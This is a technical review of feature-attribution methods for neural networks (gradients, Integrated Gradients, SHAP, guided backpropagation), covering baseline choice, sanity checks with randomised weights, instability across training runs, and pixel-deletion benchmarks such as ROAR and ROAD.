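Bilodeau and colleagues then tried to predict the answers from the attributions, using 40 different cut-offs, and plotted the rate of true positives against the rate of false positives, where guessing produces a diagonal line. SHAP and Integrated Gradients stayed close to the diagonal in almost every experiment. On tabular data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a linear model to the outputs around an input) sometimes did much better than guessing, but in many cases did not. On images, every method was close to guessing. The results were similar when the changes covered anything from 1% to 50% of a feature's range. The results are reported as curves without summary scores, so it's hard to put a number on the gradient's advantage.

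Part of the failure comes from taking a high attribution as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output, as the paper did for the recourse question. That rule fails even for a linear model, where Integrated Gradients gives wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ). If the coefficient is 2 and an applicant's income is one unit below the baseline, the attribution is −2, although a higher income would raise the score. Dividing by xⱼ − x′ⱼ would recover the coefficient. One of the paper's two baselines for tabular data was the average of each feature, so many values were below it. SHAP's baseline of training data creates the same problem. The other baseline was the minimum of each feature, so no value in the dataset was below it, which may be one reason it generally did better.

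Images of digits have a related problem. Most of their pixels are black, and with a black baseline Integrated Gradients assigns those pixels 0 regardless of how the network uses them. The experiments are therefore good evidence against the usual way of reading these attributions. The theorem applies to every rule, but the experiments are weaker evidence that trained networks often contain the bends the theorem relies on, since a better rule might have recovered more.

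### Why the plain gradient is exempt only for very small changes

A derivative depends only on the function's values arbitrarily close to the input, so the function's behavior at a distant baseline doesn't affect it. Bilodeau and colleagues use this to show that the gradient can detect, with a sensitivity and specificity of 1, whether a sufficiently small change to a feature has a noticeable effect relative to the size of the change. Complete and linear methods can still do no better than guessing at this task, however small the change.

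How small a change must be for the gradient to predict its effect accurately depends on the model. The second function in the table has a slope of −2 at t = 1, and lowering t from there raises the output until t = 0.75, where the output is 1.5. By t = 0.25 the output has fallen to 0.5, whereas extrapolating from the gradient at t = 1 gives 2.5.

Bilodeau and colleagues word their proposition as if one distance worked for every model in the class, but in their proof they choose the distance separately for each model. No single distance can work for all differentiable functions. A constant function and C(t − 1)² both have a gradient of 0 at t = 1. If t rises by 0.1, the constant function doesn't change and the other rises by 0.01C, which can be arbitrarily large. Once the user fixes the size of the change, the argument against Integrated Gradients also applies to the gradient. Either method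 then needs some outside knowledge of the model, unless the user runs the model repeatedly on changed inputs.

### What the user would need to know about the model

Knowing that the model is linear is enough for the gradient and, where a feature differs from its baseline, for Integrated Gradients.

A limit on curvature can also be enough for an attribution to bound the slope at the input. Suppose the slope of a one-feature function changes by at most C per unit. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the attribution equals the average slope, which can differ from the slope at the input by at most C/2. With C = 1, an attribution of 1 guarantees a slope of at least 0.5 at the input. The second function in the table violates any such limit because its slope jumps from 2 to −2 at a single point.

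A Lipschitz constant limits a function's slope but not how suddenly the slope changes, and Bilodeau and colleagues note that the theorem still applies under such a limit. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, only a function that rises steadily can have an attribution of 1 in this example, so that attribution would be conclusive. But an attribution of 0 fits both a function that rises to 0.5 and falls back, whose slope at the input is −1, and one that falls to −0.5 and rises back, whose slope there is +1.

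Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, asked more generally what an explanation adds to prior knowledge of a model. They start with the set of functions that the model could be. Learning the model's prediction for one input rules some of them out, and learning the explanation rules out more. They call the explanation informative if it makes the remaining set less able to fit random labels, as measured by Rademacher complexity. An explanation that rules out a few functions but leaves the set just as flexible isn't informative.

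By this standard, the gradient is informative if the model is known to be linear, with coefficients of limited size. It stops being informative if the model may differ from a linear function by even a tiny differentiable deviation of size ε. The ripple 0.001 sin(10,000x₂) from the previous section is one such deviation. The proof takes the function that best fits the random labels and bends it in a tiny region around the input until its gradient there matches the reported one. The function's values at the sampled points don't change, so knowing the gradient doesn't usefully narrow down those values. The gradient becomes informative again if the user knows that the model's gradient and curvature are both small. For decision trees, SHAP is informative if the trees are known to be shallow, but not otherwise.

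Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations from complex models are meaningless for audits unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or shows that the explanation holds throughout a region. This is fair for an auditor who wants to know how the model treats other cases. It is too strong for gradients in general, because their measure doesn't count correct information about infinitesimal changes to the case being explained. Their results also depend on which functions they assume the model could be. A trained network is unlikely to be as erratic as an arbitrary differentiable function, but a user who relies on this needs evidence for it.

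### Baselines and shifted inputs

Even someone who wants exactly what Integrated Gradients measures has to pick the baseline. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) show how much can depend on a seemingly harmless convention. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, with black encoded as 0 and white as 1, and it reached 98.3% accuracy. They then made a second version for images encoded from −1 to 0. It had the same weights, and they adjusted the constants in its first layer to cancel the shift:

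b₂ = b₁ − w · m

where m is the shift added to every image, here −1 for each pixel. Both networks compute the same output for the same picture, and their input gradients are identical too. An explanation of how the network treats the picture should therefore be the same for both.

The plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed this test, but gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline failed. A one-pixel model shows why. Its score is 2x in the first encoding and 2x + 2 in the second. A white pixel is 1 in the first encoding and 0 in the second, so gradient times input gives 2 and then 0. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the same results, because zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second. With a black baseline, which is 0 in the first encoding and −1 in the second, Integrated Gradients gives 2 both times. SmoothGrad had the same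 result as the method it averaged.

Kindermans and colleagues then made the black baseline fail as well, by adding a checkered pattern to every image instead of a uniform shift. They still defined "black" as a uniform image with the lowest pixel value in the dataset, so the pattern showed up in the attributions. In another experiment, they used a drawing of a cat to compute a shift that would make the cat appear in the gradient times input attributions for a particular digit. They limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel to keep the digit visible. The cat also appeared with Integrated Gradients, for both the zero and the black baseline, although the network's outputs had not changed.

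Integrated Gradients would have passed all these tests if the baseline had moved with the images, because the formula depends only on gradients and on the difference between input and baseline. The results are therefore a reason not to choose a baseline by its numerical value, such as zero, without considering what that value means in the encoding. This mistake is easy to make, especially when one person prepares the data and another explains the model. Kindermans and colleagues point out that anyone would notice a cat in the explanation of a digit, but might not notice the equivalent in an audio or language model. They also show that there is still a choice to make among baselines that keep their meaning, since on ordinary photographs they obtained visibly different maps from the same network by changing only the baseline.

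### When features are correlated

A faithful attribution can still mislead a user who wants to learn about the world rather than the model. Suppose a model classifies a skin lesion by its brightness, x₁, and subtracts the brightness of the surrounding skin, x₂, to correct for the lighting. The gradient of x₁ − x₂ is (1, −1), so the output is equally sensitive to both features. Yet x₂ may be unrelated to the disease. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME among the methods that give suppressor variables non-zero importance. This is a fault only if the user wants to know which features are associated with the label, because changing x₂ does change the output.

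Duplicated information causes a different problem. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, the scores 2x₁, 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂ make the same predictions on that data, but their gradients are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). Training could produce any of these scores.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to each trained model, stable across training runs, and complete all at once. Here "complete" means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that attributions add up to the output. If one model relies more on x₁ and another relies more on x₂, any fixed order of the two must contradict one of the models.

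The theorem is correct but modest, because it assumes that training can produce models with opposite rankings, which is most of what a user would want to find out. There are also reasons to be cautious about the preprint. Its three authors describe themselves as independent researchers, and it mentions no peer review. It wrongly states that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity can't coexist, although SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both. It also gives the statistical power of its main survey as 32% in one place and about 60% in another. AI agents wrote most of its 305 computer-checked proofs. The checking ensures that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold for real models.

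The paper's measurements are more useful than its theorem, though few of them concern gradients. Most come from applying SHAP to boosted decision trees, whose outputs are piecewise constant and so have zero input gradients almost everywhere. On a breast cancer dataset, two features measuring tumour size, with a correlation of 0.98, swapped ranks in 48% of comparisons between training runs. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had at least one correlated pair whose order was unstable. But correlation alone doesn't make a ranking unstable. On a set of real loan records, three correlated pairs kept their order in every run because one feature in each pair was clearly more important.

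Caraker and colleagues also trained 20 small neural networks on the breast cancer data and found that SHAP's order was unstable for 87% of feature pairs. When they kept one network and only repeated SHAP's random sampling, the figure was 11%, so most of the instability came from differences between the networks. *Signal or noise?*, an evaluation of attribution methods for electrocardiogram classifiers, similarly found that attribution maps from networks trained with different random seeds had an average correlation of only 0.52, although all the networks performed well. That study did not isolate correlated features as the cause.

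Another training run might have produced a network that ignores a hospital's tag, but that doesn't matter to an auditor who wants to know whether one particular network relies on it. It matters more to a medical researcher who uses the maps to find signs of disease, because a highlighted feature may reflect the random seed.

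## Tests that vary the weights, the training run and the input

An explanation of a network should change when the network changes and stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. Researchers have tested both requirements, mostly on image classifiers. Which changes are relevant depends on the user's question, so the same variation in an explanation can be a merit in one test and a fault in another.

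### Replacing the learned weights with random ones

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps depend on what a network has learned. They computed maps for a trained network, replaced its weights with random numbers, and computed maps for the same images again. If a method's map hardly changes, the method can't help a developer find faults in what the network learned.

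"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two ways of randomising the weights. The first starts at the output and randomises one block of layers after another until no learned weights are left. This took 17 steps in Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. The second randomises a single layer and keeps the learned weights in all the others. The paper also reports tests on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

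They measured how similar the maps were in four ways. They computed Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how the pixels rank in two maps, once with signed attributions and once with absolute values. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch, and correlated the edge directions in the two maps.

The result can depend on whether a measure keeps the signs of the attributions. For example, if three pixels have attributions of 3, 2 and −1 before randomisation and −3, 2 and 1 after it, the rank correlation is 1 with absolute values and −0.5 with signs.

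The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights were randomized, but the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps didn't, however many layers were random. With gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had random weights. These maps also still resembled the originals by the measure based on absolute values, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

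The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random numbers instead of gradients, and the structure of the images still dominated the result. The effect is strongest for images of handwritten digits, because most of their pixels are black. So these two methods respond to the weights, but a user who looks only at the shape of the map could miss this.

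### Training on shuffled labels

A second test checks whether maps depend on the relationship between images and labels. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The network did no better than chance on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels, using the digit and clothing datasets.

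| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changed | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed, with more disconnected highlights |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Signs changed, outline remained | Signs changed, outline remained |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Changed visibly, but still highlighted most of the digit |

An analyst who saw only the memorising network's map might accept it as a sensible explanation because the digit is clearly visible, which is a good reason not to judge a method by eye. Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that some methods are independent of both the model and its training data. Their results don't fully support this for guided backpropagation, because its maps changed when the labels were shuffled.

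### Why guided backpropagation can resemble an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness in an image. It uses no trained model, yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output closely resembled some saliency maps. To explain why, they analysed a tiny network that slides one 3-by-3 filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Each position that covers a pixel contributes one of the filter's nine weights if its ReLU is on, and the derivative for that pixel is the sum of these weights. In a uniform area the ReLUs are all on or all off, so every pixel gets the same value, but along an edge some are on and some are off, which makes the edge stand out.

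This can't be the whole explanation, because guided backpropagation and the plain gradient behave very differently in deep networks. In the tiny network they are identical, since the derivative arriving at every ReLU is 1 and guided backpropagation discards nothing. Adebayo and colleagues cite theoretical work by Nie, Zhang and Patel, who found that guided backpropagation partly recovers the input image, even when the weights are random.

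The altered ReLU rule may explain this. Guided backpropagation ends by adding up the first-layer filters that the image switched on, using only positive multipliers. If we ignore the first layer's bias terms, a filter switches on only where it correlates positively with the image. The sum therefore correlates positively with the image, whatever the weights in the layers above.

Suppose a patch of two pixels, (1, 0), activates the filters (1, 1) and (1, −1). If the derivative arriving at each filter is 1, the filters add up to (2, 0), which has the same pattern as the patch. In ordinary backpropagation, the derivatives could also be 1 and −1. Weighted by these derivatives, the filters add up to (0, 2), which highlights the other pixel.

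### Did the tasks make the test too hard?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the results depend on the images and labels in the test. A trained network should respond to a handwritten digit, but a random network may respond to it too, because the digit is the only object in the picture. Similar maps from the two networks would then be weak evidence about the explanation method. Many ImageNet photographs also show a single object near the centre.

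They therefore designed tasks for which the right map should differ from a random network's. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise the incomplete images. For complete digits, this network's guided backpropagation maps clearly differed from those of a random network.

In another test, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to classify which shape, if any, had been added, and another learned to classify the digit, both with 99% accuracy. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

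They also joined pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label each pair by the photograph that came from a chosen group of classes. The network was about 77% accurate. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for this network, but both photographs for a random one.

These examples refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. They are weaker evidence that it works as well as the plain gradient, because Yona and Greenfeld show individual maps and give no similarity scores. Their result is compatible with the one for the picture of a cat and a dog, where guided backpropagation gave almost the same map for both classes. A network that has learned to ignore baboons hardly responds to the baboon, whichever class the user asks about. Guided backpropagation may therefore help show what a network responds to, but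 be a poor guide to why it chose one class over another.

### Noise gets the best scores

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, accept that maps should depend on the weights, but object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. For two patches A and B, SSIM is

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] · [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

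Here μ is a patch's mean, σ² is its variance, σ_AB is the covariance between the patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the two maps are unrelated noise, their covariance is about zero, so the second factor and the whole score are close to zero. A method that ignored the model and drew random pixels would therefore look excellent. Gradients in deep ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, which gives the plain gradient an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

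The other objection is that randomising the top layers should leave part of a faithful map unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the layers above them can't either. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unaltered. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, which has skip connections, the 1,000 logits were still clearly correlated with their original values. The model had changed only partly, so a map that changed completely would have misrepresented it.

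Strong signals also tend to remain strong when they are combined with random weights. For example, two groups may have the same number of signals, with every signal in one group at least ten times as large as any in the other. If the contribution of the larger signals is positive, the contribution of the smaller ones exceeds it with a probability of at most about 3%.

This second objection weakens as more layers are randomised, and it no longer applies to the lower layers once they are random too. Guided backpropagation still gave an unchanged map at that point, so leftover learned weights can't explain its failure. The noise objection is more serious because it applies at every step.

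Binder and colleagues noted that guided backpropagation does worse than the plain gradient in tests that randomise the weights, but much better at finding regions whose blurring lowers the predicted probability. They also consider the blurring test imperfect, because it uses images that are unusual for the network. An untrained edge detector might also do well on it, because most classifiers need edges. They conclude that researchers should use randomisation only to check whether a map responds to the weights, not to rank the methods that pass.

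### Attempts to repair the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two changes. The first, a "smooth" version, averages the maps from 50 noisy copies of each image before comparing networks, so that noise contributes less to the score. The second randomises layers from the input upwards, which removes the strong early signals first. The scores of the plain gradient and SmoothGrad became worse, while those of guided backpropagation barely changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 in the network VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 in ResNet-18. If these figures are representative, noise accounts for only a small part of the differences. The averaging also changes what the test measures, because averaging the plain gradient over noisy copies gives SmoothGrad.

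Their "efficient" version drops the comparison between maps. It randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes:

score = (ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained, where ξ = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

They compute the entropy ξ by sorting the attributions into intervals, where pᵢ is the share of pixels in interval i. A positive score means the map became more complex, which they expect of a faithful method because a random network's outputs are less certain. Across four combinations of network and dataset, none of the ten methods was consistently best.

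This version avoids SSIM's bias towards noise, but entropy depends only on how many pixels get each value, not on where they are. If randomisation moved every attribution to a different pixel, the map would change but the score would still be zero. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a method ignores the weights.

### A useless map can pass

Passing the original test shows only that a map depends on the weights in some way. For example, a program could use a network's weights to seed a random number generator and display the numbers as a map. Any change to the weights would produce a new map, so the program would pass the test perfectly even though its maps explain nothing.

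The logit's gradient can pass the weight randomisation test for a similarly poor reason. Randomising the weights would remove the shared term 5x₂ of the earlier example, so the method would pass even though the original map gave the top rank to a feature with no effect on the prediction. A pass therefore doesn't show that a map answers any of users' questions, such as what would change the prediction or whether the model relies on a hospital's tag. A failure is more informative if the task is suitable and the measure keeps the signs, because a map that stays the same when the weights are randomised can't explain what training changed.

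Telling a trained network from a random one is also easier than most practical comparisons. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen compared two working classifiers, a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. The two networks' plain gradient maps had an average SSIM of 0.239. When they used guided backpropagation for the standard network and kept the plain gradient for the other, the average rose to 0.377. Some of this rise may only mean that both maps were now smooth. Still, a user who compares cleaned-up maps might conclude that two classifiers work more alike than they do.

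### Differences between training runs

The second requirement is that a map should stay stable when nothing relevant changes. For someone who wants to learn which parts of an image predict a disease, the random numbers at the start of training are irrelevant. To measure their effect on the maps, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of each network on the same data, varying only the initial weights and the random choices during training, such as the order of the images. The 30 copies of ResNet18 had similar accuracies, between 87.4% and 89.1%, on images from ten ImageNet classes.

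For each image, they averaged the 30 maps and compared the size of the average with the size of the variation around it:

signal-to-noise ratio = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

Here μ contains each pixel's average attribution across the networks, and σ contains its standard deviation. A ratio below 1 means a single network's map typically differs from the average by more than the size of the average. Unrelated maps would still have a ratio of about 0.18, because averaging only 30 of them leaves some noise.

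| Method, on ten ImageNet classes | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient of the logit | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 |
| SmoothGrad, applied to Integrated Gradients | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.470 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.370 | 2.363 | 3.171 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.748 | 1.171 | 1.253 |
| SHAP | 0.418 | 0.386 | 0.327 |
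| LIME | 0.919 | 0.997 | 0.982 |

These ratios can be converted into a rough similarity between two networks' maps of the same image, from 0 for unrelated maps to 1 for the same pattern. For ResNet18, the similarity would be about 0.25 for plain gradient maps and about 0.85 for Grad-CAM maps. On the smaller photographs of CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM was again the steadiest method, but its ratio for VGG19 was only 0.816.

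Grad-CAM's advantage may come partly from its format, because two coarse maps without negative values largely agree if both cover the middle of the picture. Woerl and colleagues also found pairs of Grad-CAM maps that a user could interpret differently, although they picked these examples by hand.

Different initial weights only partly explained why the maps differed between trained copies of a network. In a further comparison with ResNet18, the average ratio for the plain gradient was 0.694 when the copies started from different weights and 0.830 when they started from the same weights, so the remaining randomness in training was enough to produce very different maps. In smaller networks, the gradient was steadier with more filters per layer and less steady with more layers. Removing the nonlinear operations steadied it the most.

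Woerl and colleagues suggest averaging maps over many separately trained networks. Averaging over 30 networks reduces the noise by a factor of about 5.5, enough to bring every ratio in their main experiments above 1. Training that many networks takes a lot of compute. The average also doesn't describe any single network, so it suits medical researchers better than auditors. A method that gave every network the same map would do very well on this measure but fail the weight test.

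The comparison covered only convolutional networks. Woerl and colleagues left vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, to later work, so these ratios may not hold for transformers.

### Settings of the explanation method

Even for a single network and image, a map can depend on the user's choices in running the method. Bansal and colleagues varied such choices for a standard GoogLeNet, a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained version of each, using 1,735 ImageNet photographs that all four networks classified correctly.

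Some settings affect only how accurately the software approximates a fixed quantity. One is the number of noisy copies SmoothGrad uses, because the average converges as the number grows. Raising it from the default of 50 to between 100 and 800 consistently changed the maps of standard networks more than those of adversarially trained networks. The maps often looked the same even though individual pixels differed. Another such setting is LIME's random seed, which determines the parts of the image LIME hides in each trial. Changing only the seed often changed the map. Users can check for this problem by rerunning the method and can usually reduce it by taking more samples.

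Other settings, such as SmoothGrad's noise level, change the quantity itself, and the maps were highly sensitive to that noise level. Methods without gradients also have such settings. The sliding-patch method, for example, covers one square of the image at a time and records how much the prediction changes, so its result depends on the patch size. Bansal and colleagues tried it on a tennis ball 84 pixels wide against a black background. Patches up to 29 pixels wide gave a blank map, because enough of the ball was always visible. With a ball only 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the patch until it was larger than the ball. Each map correctly shows the effect of covering squares of a particular size, so the user has to choose a size that fits the question and state it with the map.

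Small changes in a setting can also matter for some uses of a map. Changing the patch width by one pixel left the maps almost identical by SSIM, but their error in locating the object varied by about 10% of its average value in the standard networks.

Averages over a dataset can hide this sensitivity to the seed. Bansal and colleagues scored LIME's maps by inserting the highest-ranked pixels into a blank image and recording how quickly the class probability rose, then averaged the scores over all photographs for each setting. Changing the number of regions LIME divides an image into caused 130.5 times as much variation in this average as changing the seed. The seed's effects on individual images probably cancel out in the average, so a method can score steadily on a benchmark even if its map of any one photograph depends on chance.

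### Nearly identical inputs

Two photographs that look the same and get the same prediction can have very different maps. Bansal and colleagues added random noise to each of their 1,735 photographs and compared the plain gradient before and after. For one photograph, of a goblet, the SSIM between the two maps was 0.22 for the standard GoogLeNet and 0.47 for the standard ResNet-50. For the adversarially trained versions, the SSIM was 0.74 and 0.81.

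Over all the photographs, the rank correlation was about 36 times as high for the adversarially trained networks as for the standard ones. The ratio is so large because the standard networks' correlation was close to zero. It can't have averaged more than about 0.03, since a correlation can't exceed 1. Bansal and colleagues call the noise large, so this result doesn't show how the maps respond to changes too small to see.

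Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2019), looked for small changes to the input that alter an explanation the most while keeping the predicted label the same. This tests the worst case, which matters if someone may be trying to mislead the user. Random noise is closer to the difference between two photos of the same scene.

A gradient can be correct at both inputs and still change this much if the function has high curvature. The slope of the earlier ripple, 0.001 sin(10,000x₂), falls from 10 to −10 as x₂ rises from 0 to about 0.0003.

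To learn how the classifier treats this photograph and others like it, a user can add small amounts of noise to the image, check that the prediction stays the same, and compute the map for each noisy copy. A single map isn't a reliable answer if the highlighted regions change from copy to copy. Even when the regions are stable, the user still needs evidence that the maps are faithful to the model. Stable maps are even weaker evidence when the model comes from someone with a reason to mislead, since a developer can alter a model so that its maps hide what it relies on.

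## Tests that remove pixels or plant the answer

A map can be stable and respond to the network's weights but still highlight the wrong pixels. To test for this, researchers delete the pixels that the map ranks highest and measure how the classifier's output changes, or they build images in which they already know where the evidence is.

### Deleting pixels

A deletion test ranks an image's pixels by attribution, replaces them step by step with a supposedly uninformative value, and runs the classifier after each step. If the highest-ranked pixels go first, a faithful ranking should make the output fall quickly. If the lowest-ranked go first, the output should hardly fall. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, describe a common score, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

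AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) Σₖ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)]

Here f is the probability of the class the network originally predicted, x₀ is the original image, xₖ is the image after k deletions, and L is the number of deletions. If two deletions lower the probability from 0.9 to 0.5 and then to 0.1, the score is (0.4 + 0.8)/3 = 0.4. Researchers usually report the average over many images.

The test runs the model itself on masked images, but these look like nothing in the training data. A photograph covered in grey dots may confuse a classifier wherever the dots are. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the mean colour. A new network trained on photographs with the same kind of damage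 reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still in the damaged photographs, so the first network failed mainly because they were unfamiliar.

The drop to 0.5% shows how the network handles damaged photographs, but it is a poor measure of how much the deleted pixels mattered in the intact photograph.

### Which output to measure

Many deletion tests record the change in the logit. Srinivas and Fleuret object that this measures the wrong thing. If a logit describes how typical an image is of its class, as they propose, then the change in the logit is the logarithm of a ratio of densities:

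Sₖ(x′) − Sₖ(x) = log [p(x′ | k) / p(x | k)]

A map would then score well if removing the pixels it highlights makes the picture less typical of the class, whether or not the removal affects the choice between classes.

The objection also holds without the density interpretation, because softmax cancels any term that all the logits share. In the earlier classifier, the logits are 2x₁ + 5x₂ and −2x₁ + 5x₂, and they share the term 5x₂. At x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1, setting x₂ to zero lowers the first logit from 6 to 1 but leaves the first class's probability at 0.88. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the logit only to 5, but the probability falls to 0.5. A map that ranks x₂ first would therefore score higher on a test based on the logit, although x₂ has no effect on the prediction. For this reason, Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy.

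*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) computes all its deletion scores from probabilities. It also proposes a score for maps meant to explain why a network chose one class over another. This score tracks the gap between the two classes' probabilities as the highlighted regions are removed. An ordinary deletion test tracks only one class, so it can't show whether a map explains that choice.

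Probabilities have their own drawback when the network is very confident. In experiments by Tomsett and colleagues, the network gave its predicted class a probability of at least 0.99 on 59% of the test images. Deleting pixels that count against that class could hardly raise the probability further, so identifying those pixels could hardly improve a map's score.

### How far the scores agree

Tomsett and colleagues applied deletion scores to a small convolutional network with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They compared four explanation methods with an edge detector: the size of the plain gradient, gradient times input, a version of SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes relevance back through the layers by its own rules. They replaced deleted pixels with either the average colour or a random colour.

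The ranking of the methods depended on the replacement colour and the order of deletion. When the highest-ranked pixels were deleted first, gradient times input did best if the average colour replaced them, and SHAP did best if random colours did. When the lowest-ranked pixels were deleted first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best and gradient times input did worst.

Tomsett and colleagues suggest that an edge detector can do so well because it ranks large areas of uniform colour low, and painting over those areas loses little information. They also point out that giving all the pixels along an edge the average colour changes the edge's contrast without removing it, so it is hard for a map of edges to score well when the highest-ranked pixels are removed first.

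The ranking also changed from image to image. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Tomsett and colleagues treated each image as a rater of the methods and found inter-rater reliability of at most 0.48. People who design psychological tests often regard anything below 0.65 as unreliable. Without the edge detector, whose rank varied less across images than those of the other methods, the highest value was 0.37.

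Some of this disagreement may be real, because one method may suit a picture of a frog and another a picture of a truck. The tests with the two fill colours also measure slightly different things about the network. Even so, a user can learn little about a particular map from the method's average score. Tomsett and colleagues studied only one network and present their results as a warning rather than a general finding. Elisha and colleagues used larger networks and report that their trends stayed the same whether they filled the deleted areas with black, blur or noise.

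### Removing pixels and training again

Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR) to deal with the unfamiliar images. They compute a map for every training and test image, replace the top-ranked share of pixels with the mean colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. Because the new network was trained on images with these grey areas, a drop in its accuracy should reflect lost information. A better ranking should produce a larger drop.

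The researchers used ImageNet, a set of bird photographs and a set of food photographs. For each dataset, they removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels and trained five ResNet-50 networks for each combination of method and percentage. They included two controls that ignore the model, a random ranking and an edge detector.

The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than the random ranking on every dataset, whatever share of pixels was removed. They also did no better than the edge detector. SmoothGrad didn't help, and it made the results worse for the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients.

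Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the attributions from each noisy copy before averaging them, and VarGrad computes their variance. If a pixel's derivative is 3 in one copy and −3 in another, SmoothGrad gives it 0, while the other two methods give it 9, so they rank a pixel highly when the output is sensitive to it in either direction.

The signs of the attributions may also explain part of the poor result for the basic methods. Squaring their attributions, without any averaging, made them slightly better than random. Squaring can't change an order based on absolute values, so Hooker and colleagues probably ranked the original attributions with their signs. A pixel with a large negative derivative would then have counted as one of the least important. Most saliency maps display absolute values, so the relevant result for their users is the one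 for squared attributions, which were only slightly better than random.

### What the mask gives away

Retraining creates a new problem, because the network can learn from the grey area itself. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture, and the test uses a good map to grey out the object. The retrained network can still answer perfectly by checking which side is grey, so accuracy doesn't fall and the good map gets a bad score.

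Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, separate this leak from what the test is meant to measure. Let C be the class, M the mask that records which pixels are missing, and x′ the altered image. Mutual information, I, is how much knowing one thing reveals about another. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

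The left side determines how accurate the new network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the surviving pixel values, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third cancels the second to the extent that the altered image hides where the mask was. A uniform grey fill leaves the mask visible, so the third term is close to zero and barely reduces the second.

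They measured the leak on CIFAR-10 by training a network on the masks alone. Its accuracy reached almost 80% for one method, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

Their alternative, ROAD, disguises which pixels were removed. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours (1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one) and adds a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all their values together. Rong and colleagues then ranked eight methods in different ways and measured how well the rankings agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

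| Rankings compared | Uniform fill | Fill from neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Top pixels first and bottom pixels first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Top pixels first and bottom pixels first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, top pixels first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, bottom pixels first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Since retraining hardly affected the ranking any more, ROAD skips it. This cut the time to test one method from 65 minutes to about 33 seconds, and the test is again run on the user's own network.

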